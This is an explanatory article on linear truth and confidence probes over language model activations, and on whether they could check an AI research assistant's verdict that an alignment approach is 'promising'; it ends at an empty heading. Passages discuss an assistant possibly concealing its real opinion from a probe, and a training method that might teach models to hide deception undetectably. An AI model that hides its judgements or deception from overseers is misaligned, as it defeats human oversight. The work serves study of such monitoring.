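# Truth and confidence probes on evaluative research claims

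## What truth probes and confidence probes measure

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. A confidence probe has the same form but estimates the probability that the model's own answer to a question is correct. Researchers developed both on material with known answers, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, arithmetic and trivia. Many sentences that people would like to check have no answer key. "This approach is promising" combines fact and forecast with some value and taste, and it is unclear what a probe would measure on such a sentence.

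Suppose an AI research assistant reviews several proposals in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and writes of one, "this alignment approach is promising". People who may hand safety research over to AI systems have a reason to want a check on that sentence beyond reading the assistant's arguments. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates evaluating an output, such as by reading a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it. Experiments and formal proofs make some alignment research fairly easy to evaluate. People mostly have to evaluate the conceptual part by thinking it through, and human experts disagree about which existing work is good. They therefore have to rely more on evidence about the process, and Carlsmith counts tools for looking inside a model as one source of it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*,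 a 2026 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that people would first have to test any such tool in some other case and then need a reason to think its results transfer. A probe that works on statements about cities has passed a test of this kind, but people would still need a reason to think its results transfer to claims about research.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the activation at the final token of a statement, often the full stop, because the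 model can draw on every earlier word at that point. Those earlier words include any instructions, any previous conversation and anything that sets up a persona (the character the model plays, by default a helpful assistant). The same sentence can therefore produce different activations in different contexts.

A linear probe turns an activation h into a number with one formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

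Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually find w and b by logistic regression, which leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b until the outputs fit the labels (1 for true, 0 for false) as closely as possible.

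There is also a method that needs no fitting. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = (mean of true) − (mean of false)

If true and false statements separate along w, researchers call it a truth direction.

This invented example shows the arithmetic with two numbers per activation instead of 4,096. The four true statements below have an average activation of (3, 2) and the four false ones (1, 1), so the difference of means is w = (2, 1). Setting b to −5.5 puts the probe's halfway mark at the midpoint of the two averages.

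| Statement | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 3) | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (4, 1) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (2, 3) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | true | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Lyon is in Belgium | false | (2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Lima is in Egypt | false | (1, 1) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Cairo is in Vietnam | false | (1, 0) | −3.5 | 0.03 |
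| Hanoi is in Peru | false | (0, 1) | −4.5 | 0.01 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets six of the eight right and gets Hanoi in Vietnam and Lyon in Belgium wrong. No other choice of w and b would get all eight right, because the point for Lyon lies directly between the points for two true statements.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can pick different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. If the statements also vary in another feature, and the direction for that feature is not at right angles to the direction for truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference. The resulting probe classifies the training statements well but points away from the direction along which the model represents truth. The difference of means avoids this problem as long as the other feature varies independently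 of truth.

### AUROC, transfer and steering

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table has 16 pairs of a true and a false statement, and the probe orders 15 of them correctly. The exception is that it scores Lyon in Belgium above Hanoi in Vietnam. Its AUROC is therefore 0.94, even though its accuracy is 75%. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the ranking is backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, such as whether statements with a score of 0.8 are true about 80% of the time.

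Transfer is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another kind. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on the negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the original kind of sentence. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked the false ones above the true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. One possible explanation, which Marks and Tegmark offer for a similar pattern, is that early activations represent something like how closely two names are associated. "Paris is not in France" would then get a high score because its activations would be similar to those for "Paris is in France". The variety of the training data also matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane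 Inside LLMs*, found that a probe trained on a single question set scored 82% on that set and averaged 54% on others, while training on more than 40 datasets gave about 70% on new kinds of task. Researchers still disagree about how far truth directions transfer.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to see whether its output changes. In the invented example, adding (2, 1) to the average false activation, (1, 1), gives the average true activation, (3, 2). If the model then treats a false statement as true, that is evidence that the direction helps produce its answers. A probe's accuracy cannot provide this evidence, because a classifier can detect information in the activations that the model never uses.

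### What Marks and Tegmark trained on

Linear probes predate current language models. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced them on image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to tell true statements from false ones, but other researchers soon found that the classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark investigated whether a model has one representation of truth that covers different topics and sentence forms, or only features that correlate with truth in a particular dataset.

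In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark worked with the LLaMA-2 models and built their main datasets from templates: a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English word, one number is larger or smaller than another, plus versions with "not", "and" and "or". They kept to simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements because a probe's failure on a hard or vague one could mean either that the model has no representation of truth or that it has not learned the answer. The second explanation is unlikely for "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also limited "truth" to the factuality of declarative statements, which excluded dishonest expressions of opinion such as "I like that plan". The research assistant's "this alignment approach is promising" is much closer to that sentence than to anything in the probes' training data.

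In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later checked this result by training classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, without a language model. These classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons, so a probe's high score on those same datasets shows little. On the Spanish translations, the classifier trained on number comparisons scored 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes reached 0.97, so overlap in wording cannot explain the probes' transfer.

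The steering results were more mixed. Marks and Tegmark measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified about as well. But a difference-of-means direction from probable and improbable text, which contained no true or false statements, scored 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because probable wording and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish test statements, though Marks and Tegmark listed the result among those they could not explain. A successful steering test therefore does not by itself show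 that a direction represents truth.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements also cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", "verifiable" or "believed by educated people". For example, almost everyone who knows where Paris is agrees about it, and anyone can verify it. The distinction hardly matters for a city's location, but it matters for research directions, because a direction can be good when few people believe in it and a popular one can fail.

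### Probes without labels

Answer keys are scarce for research judgements, which makes a probe that needs none look attractive. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built one that uses only the consistency between a statement and its negation. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", answers it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and gives each version a probability, p₊ and p₋. Before that, it subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions and of all the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word comes last. Training then minimises

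(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one of the two towards 0. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, excluding one model that had already trained on most of them. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%.

Neither of these two conditions refers to truth. Burns and colleagues point out that any two mutually exclusive answers can be used, and they used "positive" and "negative" for film and product reviews. "Promising" and "not promising" would also qualify. The method would probably return some direction for that pair whether or not there is a fact about which answer is correct.

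### Confidence probes and spoken answers

A confidence probe uses the same formula, but its label is whether the model answered a question correctly. The model answers, someone marks the answer right or wrong, and the probe learns to predict the mark from the activations. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* with two models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained the probe on the activation just before the final answer, using 10,000 trivia questions, and compared it with the confidence the models stated in words. The probe's calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. On one set of questions that Qwen3-14B got right only 27% of the time, the error was 0.529 for stated confidence and 0.014 for the probe.

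Most of this success came from separating questions that a model tends to get right from questions it tends to get wrong. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUROC was only about 0.65, and picking the answer with the highest probe score did little better than a majority vote. A confidence probe may also rely on the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer or the difficulty of the problem, since *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that all three predict the same label.

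Forecasts can also be used to train probes once their outcomes are known. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a model's forecast will turn out correct, with an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model has begun to reason. This gives some reason to think a confidence probe could work for the part of "promising" that is a forecast. The rest of the judgement can't be checked against an outcome, so to train a confidence probe on it, someone would have to decide which of the assistant's verdicts to mark as correct.

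A probe and a model's stated answer often disagree, but this usually doesn't show that the model knows the truth and states something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of why in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared the probabilities that GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both very small by present standards, gave to answers with the output of a linear probe. On a set of crowdsourced factual claims, the probe for GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time and the model 50.4%; on yes-or-no questions from web searches, the figures were 62.5% and 61.8%. In many disagreements the model was confident and wrong while the probe was uncertain, which they called confabulation. In others, the probe and the model were each better on different questions. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, which earlier work had described as deception, were rare except among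 the crowdsourced claims, where the probe also made many errors. The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, since it had labelled examples to learn from and the models had none.

If the research assistant writes "promising" and a probe returns 0.3, the assistant may be concealing its opinion. The score may also reflect uncertainty in the probe's estimate, or the probe may work poorly on this kind of sentence.

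### The target of a probe

A probe's target is the variable its output tracks. The target can differ from the label, because a probe can learn any feature that separates the labelled examples. Garg re-examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only the words of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracies cannot show whether the model represents anything about the user beyond the words.

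Further tests are needed to establish what a probe measures. One test, which Garg used, is to check how well the text alone predicts the labels. Another is to collect cases where two candidate targets give opposite answers and see which one the probe follows. For example, negated sentences can separate truth from word association. Transfer to a new topic is weaker evidence if the candidate targets still agree there. Lu (2026) argues in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that probes trained on correctness may follow the model's own verdict and still transfer well.

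A probe's score for "this alignment approach is promising" might track whether the claim is true, whether it can be true or false at all, or whether the model would endorse it. It might also track what the model prefers, or a general sense of good and bad that covers films and moral acts as well as research. It could also follow the opinion of whoever the model is writing for, or how far experts would agree. For statements about cities and Spanish nouns, most of these either coincide with truth or do not arise. No published experiment appears to have run a truth probe on research judgements, so the evidence for choosing among these possibilities has to come from work on moral statements, opinions and preferences.

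## What it means to call a research approach promising

Someone who calls a research approach promising makes several claims at once, and two people can agree on some of them but not others. Suppose a team wants to reduce deception by rewarding a language model, after each task, for honestly reporting anything it did wrong. In a trial on a small model, the share of deceptive answers in a test of 1,000 questions fell from 20% to 5%. The team asks for a year's funding to try the method on larger models, and the research assistant writes that the approach is promising.

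### Five parts of the judgement

The judgement starts from facts that anyone with the test records can check, such as the fall from 20% to 5%. These facts are the part of the judgement most similar to the statements about cities that researchers used to train truth probes.

Calling a research approach promising also involves forecasts. The trial matters mainly for what it suggests about stronger models, and nobody can check that yet. The forecast "The method will still work on stronger models" is too vague to settle even later unless it specifies the models, the size of the effect and the date. With those details, it will turn out to be right or wrong.

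"Promising" also needs a comparison class and a standard. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is a better use of limited resources than the alternatives. Both answers depend on costs, which vary with who does the work. A company that already runs large models could do the follow-up cheaply, while a university group might need its whole budget for it.

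Philosophers disagree about the standard too. Larry Laudan proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it makes faster progress in solving problems than its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990) criticises this proposal in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Duerr and Fischer object that the rate of progress depends partly on how many people are working on a tradition. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when physicists had largely turned to other topics, and then revived. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, would instead judge a project by how well it responds to experiments and to other changes around it. A further line of argument inspired by Paul Feyerabend challenges even minimal general criteria.

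Then someone has to weigh the risks against the benefits. Suppose two researchers, Mara and Tom, accept the trial results and agree that the method has a 30% chance of working on stronger models and a 10% chance of teaching models to hide their deception so well that nobody notices. They also agree on what would follow in each case. They call an approach promising if its expected value is above zero, on a scale where success adds 100 and the year's work subtracts 10. Mara scores undetected deception at −100, and Tom scores it at −300.

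| Outcome | Probability | Value to Mara | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on stronger models | 0.3 | +100 | +100 |
| Teaches models to hide deception | 0.1 | −100 | −300 |
| Has no lasting effect | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the year's work | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Expected value | | +10 | −10 |

Mara calls the approach promising and Tom does not, although they have the same information. The verdict changes when the value assigned to undetected deception crosses −200. If the same team could instead run a project that Mara values at +15, she would fund that project but still think this one worth pursuing.

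The example stipulates that Tom and Mara expect the same consequences, which is rarely true of people in real disagreements. If Tom instead weighed undetected deception more heavily because he expected it to cause a disaster, he and Mara would disagree about a forecast, and evidence could help. Duerr and Fischer think that such weighing usually cannot be turned into a calculation. They leave it to the judgement of competent evaluators and accept that rational evaluators may disagree.

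The last part is taste. Some researchers enjoy a method that fits into one equation and find one made of many small fixes dull. This preference is partly practical, since simpler ideas are easier to work with, and Duerr and Fischer count simplicity as a saving in effort. The rest is taste. Stern (1988) contrasts saying "I like this painting" with calling it beautiful, which invites other people to share the judgement and may require an argument. Philosophy Talk's *There's Taste... Then There's Taste* traces a similar point to Immanuel Kant. "Promising" is like "beautiful" in this respect, because a researcher who calls an approach promising implies that other people should take an interest in it too, while one who says she finds it interesting reports something about herself.

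### Shared criteria and different verdicts

Disagreements like Mara and Tom's also occur among scientists who share the same criteria. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn considers them a shared basis for choosing theories, but they are imprecise and conflict with one another. For example, the oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals are more alike than the ores they come from. Chemists could reasonably disagree about which success mattered more.

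Even a single criterion, such as simplicity, can be read in two ways. Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's as an explanation of the general pattern of planetary motion, because it needed one circle per planet instead of two. But calculating a planet's position on a given day took about as much work with either system.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has argued that the problem is worse than Kuhn thought. Three approaches might rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on simplicity; and C, A, B on fruitfulness. Two of the three criteria then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so counting criteria gives no consistent overall ranking. Okasha applies Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows more generally that no method of combining such rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* responds that the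 threat disappears if individual scientists contribute the subjective element that Kuhn described. This keeps the choice rational, but it also means that the criteria alone do not determine whether an approach is promising.

### Accepting a hypothesis and pursuing it

A researcher can think an idea is worth working on without believing it is true. Laudan placed the first judgment in the context of pursuit and the second in the context of acceptance. Fischer writes in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that Laudan needed the distinction to make sense of how new theories arise and come to challenge established ones. A new theory nearly always has less evidence than its established rival. If scientists worked only on the theory with the most evidence, the new one would never get the chance to catch up.

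Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, illustrates the difference with research on stomach ulcers. In 1980 the medical consensus was that excess acid caused them. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and an influential study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless began to investigate whether bacteria caused many ulcers, and later won a Nobel prize for their work. Fleisher gives the bacterial theory an illustrative probability of 0.15 at the time. Almost nobody was working on it, which was some reason to doubt it, because other scientists had presumably judged it unlikely. But the neglect was also a reason to pursue the theory, because one more researcher would contribute more there than to a theory many people were already studying.

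Fleisher gives several other reasons to pursue a theory that are weak evidence for it or even evidence against it. Most testable theories are false, but a test is informative whatever the result. An anomaly, a fact that a theory has trouble explaining, makes the theory less likely to be true but gives researchers something specific to investigate. Early failures of the honest-report method could likewise be a reason to pursue it if they showed exactly when models leave things out of their reports.

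High stakes can justify pursuing an approach that is very unlikely to succeed. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, reconstructs an argument from Plato in which Socrates recommends inquiry even though it may not lead to knowledge. If gaining knowledge is worth 1,000 units and wasted effort loses 1, then a 0.001 probability of success gives an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 1 = 0.001, just above zero. Someone who reasons this way can recommend an approach while being almost certain that it will fail.

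In 1980, a well-informed reader should have thought it unlikely that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, but could still have agreed that the bacterial theory was promising. A theory can also be very likely true without being called promising, because nobody uses that word for a theory that is thoroughly established. Testing a truth probe on both kinds of cases could show whether its score for "this theory is promising" merely repeats the model's estimate that the theory is true.

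Researchers can also be committed to their own theories without believing them. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement and argues that it explains why researchers advocate their theories despite widespread disagreement. An author can therefore sincerely call her own proposal promising while expecting it to fail, and language models learn the word "promising" partly from such authors.

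Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason supports pursuing a research approach. Fleisher argues that reasons for pursuit, like evidence, concern knowledge, because they help inquiry succeed. David Thorstad, whose view Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* summarises, holds that norms of knowledge apply to beliefs, and that people should decide what to investigate as they decide anything else, by weighing all their reasons. If Thorstad is right, calling an approach promising is closer to giving advice than to reporting a finding.

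### How much evidence is enough

Values may affect the factual part of the judgement as well. Rudner pointed out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

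A short calculation makes the point precise. Let p be the probability that the honest-report method really reduces deception, A the cost of accepting this if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × A < p × R, which is the same as p > A / (A + R)

If wrongly trusting the method is as bad as wrongly discarding it, the threshold for accepting the claim "the method reduces deception" is a probability of 0.5. If wrongly trusting it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Two people who both estimate the probability at 0.8 could therefore disagree about whether to accept the claim, even though it looks like a plain statement of fact.

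Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take such risks long before they accept a theory, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. One of her examples is the level of statistical significance in animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms about cancer but misses more real effects, and the same experiment cannot reduce both errors. In the invented trial, someone had to decide which answers were deceptive. Counting only outright lies would leave out misleading half-truths, and including them might change the fall from 20% to 5%. Anyone who trained a probe on those labels would build the same decision into it.

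Jeffrey replies to Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The hypothesis that a vaccine contains no active polio virus might be probable enough to justify inoculating monkeys but not children, so how bad it would be to be wrong depends on how the hypothesis is used. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so has already decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, instead argue that the possibility of error does not by itself show that scientists need social values to set their standards of evidence, and that disagreements about social values are harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence.

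A truth probe fits Jeffrey's picture fairly well, because it outputs a probability and lets the user choose the cut-off. A speaker who calls an approach "promising" has already applied her own cut-off, so the word does not fit that picture. It would involve values even if Rudner and Douglas were wrong that accepting a hypothesis does. "Promising" is about which problems to work on, and Douglas notes that philosophers widely accept a role for values in that choice.

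### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Reviewers also call research rigorous, sloppy, elegant or superficial. Philosophers call such words thick terms, a label Bernard Williams made popular in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A thick term both describes and evaluates, whereas a thin term such as "good" evaluates but describes very little. A reviewer who calls research "rigorous" tells the reader something about how the researchers worked and usually also expresses approval.

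One view is that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word like "rigorous" are separable. The word would then mean something like "careful at every step and checked against other explanations", plus approval of work with those features. People sometimes use it without the approval, as in "rigorous but pointless". The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen has argued that listeners infer the evaluation from how people normally use a thick term, and that it is not part of the term's meaning.

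John McDowell argued against separating the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term. He doubted that someone who did not understand the term's point could learn to apply it to new cases. A rigorous proof, a rigorous experiment and a rigorous set of interviews have few visible features in common. They may be united by each taking the precautions that matter for its purpose, and judging which precautions matter is itself an evaluation. Defenders of separation can reply that many ordinary descriptive words, such as "game", also cover cases with no obvious shared feature.

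A researcher who had trained a probe on "rigorous" and "not rigorous" could test it on papers that are careful but trivial and on papers that are careless but exciting. This would show whether the probe tracked the care that "rigorous" describes or the approval it expresses. If McDowell is right, however, the researcher could not expect the probe to identify rigorous work in an unfamiliar field after removing the approval from its direction.

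### Can the evaluative part be true or false?

Apart from facts and forecasts, the judgment that an approach is promising contains a standard, a set of weights and some taste. A truth probe can measure the truth of what remains only if it is truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton describes the traditional view that when two people disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, but two people can hold opposing values without either being mistaken. Philosophers call it faultless disagreement when two people hold opposite beliefs and neither is at fault. Mara and Tom's disagreement looks like an example, and the main positions on truth-aptness explain it differently.

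**Realism.** Realists hold that the approach is either promising or not, whatever anyone thinks of it. This view is easiest to defend once a goal is fixed. Hempel, in *Scientific Rationality*, describes the rules of logic as instrumental norms, which tell people how to reach an objective such as drawing true conclusions from true premises. In the same way, whether a project would help to reduce deception at a given cost is a factual question, though a hard one. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, defends the methods of science as reliable means of reaching the truth, but grants that scientists need judgement to decide how much each one matters. Notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* argue against Kuhn that a cult can also have stable values and debate them at length, so an account of science has to explain why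 scientific criteria lead to true theories.

Realism is harder to defend when people disagree about the goal or the weights. Mara and Tom already agree on the facts, the forecasts and the consequences, so it is hard to say what fact one of them has missed. J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics* (1977), argued that objective values would have to be unlike anything else in the world. He concluded that moral claims are truth-apt but all false, a position called error theory. If error theory also applied to research, an accurate truth probe would give every claim of the form "this is promising" a low score.

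According to **expressivism**, saying "this approach is promising" expresses an attitude, such as approval or a readiness to support the work, rather than describing the approach. A. J. Ayer defended an early version for moral language in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). If expressivism is right, Mara and Tom remain opposed after agreeing on the facts because they want different things to happen.

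Expressivism's main difficulty, which philosophers call the Frege–Geach problem, comes from sentences that use an evaluative word without expressing the attitude. The following argument is plainly valid: if the approach is promising, the foundation should fund it; the approach is promising; so the foundation should fund it. But someone who states only the first premise does not express approval of the approach. If "promising" expresses approval only in the second premise, its meaning seems to change between the premises, and the argument should fail. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have tried to show how attitudes can support this kind of reasoning. Many expressivists also allow people to call evaluative claims true, because they think "it is true that the approach is promising" adds nothing to "the approach is promising". If truth is understood in this thin sense, a probe has nothing to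 track beyond the attitude itself. How a model represents statements that it cannot settle is a separate, experimental question.

Contextualists think that evaluative words work similarly to "tall", which means one thing for a child and another for a basketball player. When Mara calls the approach promising, she means that it is promising by the standard relevant in her conversation. Contextualism explains well why the comparison class matters, since "promising for a small university group" and "promising for a company with a large budget" are different claims.

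Contextualism accounts less well for disagreement. If Mara means "promising by my standard" and Tom means "not promising by mine", their claims don't contradict each other. Yet Tom can naturally answer "No, it isn't", and they will go on arguing. Contextualists can reply that people in one conversation usually assume a shared standard. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have suggested that such disputes are often about which standard to use, even when nobody mentions it.

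**Relativism.** Relativists want Mara and Tom to be able to disagree about a single claim without either being mistaken. Max Kölbel shows in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) why ordinary truth does not allow this. If the approach is promising, Tom's belief is untrue, and if it isn't, Mara's is, so one of them is mistaken. This does not follow if truth depends on a perspective and a person is mistaken only when her belief is untrue from her own perspective.

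Peter Lasersohn made a similar proposal in 2005 for words such as "fun" and "tasty". "The chili is tasty" has the same content for everyone, but its truth depends on a judge, who is often the speaker. John MacFarlane, in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), gives this role to whoever is assessing the claim. On this account, an adult who loved fish sticks as a child and now dislikes them should take back her old claim that they are tasty, even though it fitted her tastes at the time. A researcher whose priorities have changed would likewise have to take back an old verdict of "promising", even without new evidence.

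Relativism makes it unclear what a speaker is trying to get right. Gareth Evans objected to related views about time that nobody can aim to speak correctly if correctness keeps changing with the occasion of assessment. It is also unclear why Mara should argue with Tom if she accepts that his belief is true from his perspective. MacFarlane answers that such arguments help people bring their attitudes into line. That is a plausible reason to argue about funding, where a group has to reach one decision. People also expect reasons for calling something "promising", unlike "tasty", and many of those reasons concern facts and forecasts that someone can get wrong.

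The table applies each position to Mara and Tom, assuming they still agree on all the facts and forecasts. The last column is an inference from the philosophy, not an experimental result.

| Position | Mara says "promising", Tom says "not promising" | What a probe would have to track |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | At least one of them is wrong | Whether the approach meets the correct standard, even where the model, its user and most experts misjudge it |
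| Expressivism | Their attitudes conflict, and neither has misdescribed the approach | A state in the model that works like approval or readiness to support the approach |
| Contextualism | Both can be right, each by the standard in use | Whether the approach meets the standard that the context supplies, so the score should change when that standard changes |
| Relativism | Each is right from one perspective and wrong from the other | Truth relative to a particular judge, so someone must first choose whose perspective counts |

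## Statements that are neither true nor false to a model

The usual truth probe sorts statements into two classes, true and false, so it has no class for statements that are neither. It converts every activation into a number between 0 and 1, whether the activation comes from a sentence about a city, a line of a recipe or "this approach is promising". For example, the invented probe with w = (2, 1) and b = −5.5 gives 0.998 to an activation of (6, 0), which is unlike any of the eight activations in its table.

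A score near 0.5 is ambiguous. The same probe gives exactly 0.5 to (2, 1.5), the midpoint between the average true and average false activations, and to (−2, 9.5), which is far from both averages. The midpoint activation could come from a statement that the model is unsure about, while the distant one could come from any sentence on which the probe's direction carries no information. If a probe returned 0.5 for "this approach is promising", a reader could not tell from the score alone which of these had happened.

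Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) try to solve this problem by adding a third class in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Their paper reports the main experiment on statements that a model has no grounds to call true or false.

### Three assumptions and a new definition

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions behind most earlier probes. One is that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of a single axis, so that weak support for a statement counts as support for its negation.

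Labels taken from the world do not always describe what a model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has learned neither that it is true nor that it is false. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn what the people who wrote the labels know.

They also reject the assumption that the last token carries the signal. In one of their examples, a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3-8B scored a false statement 0.39 at its full stop, which is on the correct side of the threshold, but the score rose to 0.95 at the question mark of a short question that followed. An assistant's review of a proposal is running prose, so this problem would come up constantly.

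Their own definition uses two thresholds. Let φ be a statement, ¬φ its negation and K what the model learned in training. Then φ is

- true to the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false to the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds

This definition concerns how much support a statement has and leaves open whether the statement can be true at all. Suppose a model shares Mara and Tom's estimate that the honest-report method has a 30% chance of working on stronger models. With both thresholds at 0.8, "the method will work" is neither true nor false to the model, because the statement has a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.7. With both thresholds at 0.6, the statement is false to the model. A statement about a town the model has never heard of can also count as neither, but there the model has no evidence to weigh. For a forecast, the probability is more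 useful than the three-way label.

### How sAwMIL works

The method, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), reads every token and learns which ones matter.

1. Put the activations of all the tokens in a statement into one "bag" and label the bag. Bags from true statements are positive, and bags from all other statements are negative.
2. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two groups. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. A positive bag needs only one positive token, so the requirement applies to its average score, which should be at least (2 − n)/n for a bag of n tokens. For eight tokens that is −0.75.
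3. Use this classifier to score each token in the positive bags. Relabel a token as positive only if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Relabel the rest as negative.
4. Discard the bags and fit an ordinary support vector machine to the individual tokens with their new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for "false" and for "neither", each time against the other two classes. A further regression turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

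The last stage is conformal prediction, a general technique for turning a classifier's scores into a set of plausible labels. It needs calibration statements, which have known labels and played no part in training. For each one, the method measures how badly the probe's output fits the correct label:

misfit = (1 − (probability of that label − highest probability of any other label)) / 2

Suppose a new statement scores 0.7 for "true", 0.2 for "false" and 0.1 for "neither". Its misfit is 0.25 if the right label is "true", 0.75 if it is "false" and 0.8 if it is "neither". Suppose also that of 99 calibration statements, 39 have a misfit of at least 0.25, four of at least 0.75 and two of at least 0.8. Adding one to each count and dividing by 100 gives 0.40, 0.05 and 0.03. The method keeps every label whose result is above 0.1, which here is only "true". The probe abstains unless the method keeps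 exactly one label.

With the cut-off at 0.1, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee holds only if the new statements and the calibration statements are effectively random draws from the same pool. It would not apply to "this approach is promising" if the probe had been calibrated on statements about cities.

### The test on 16 models

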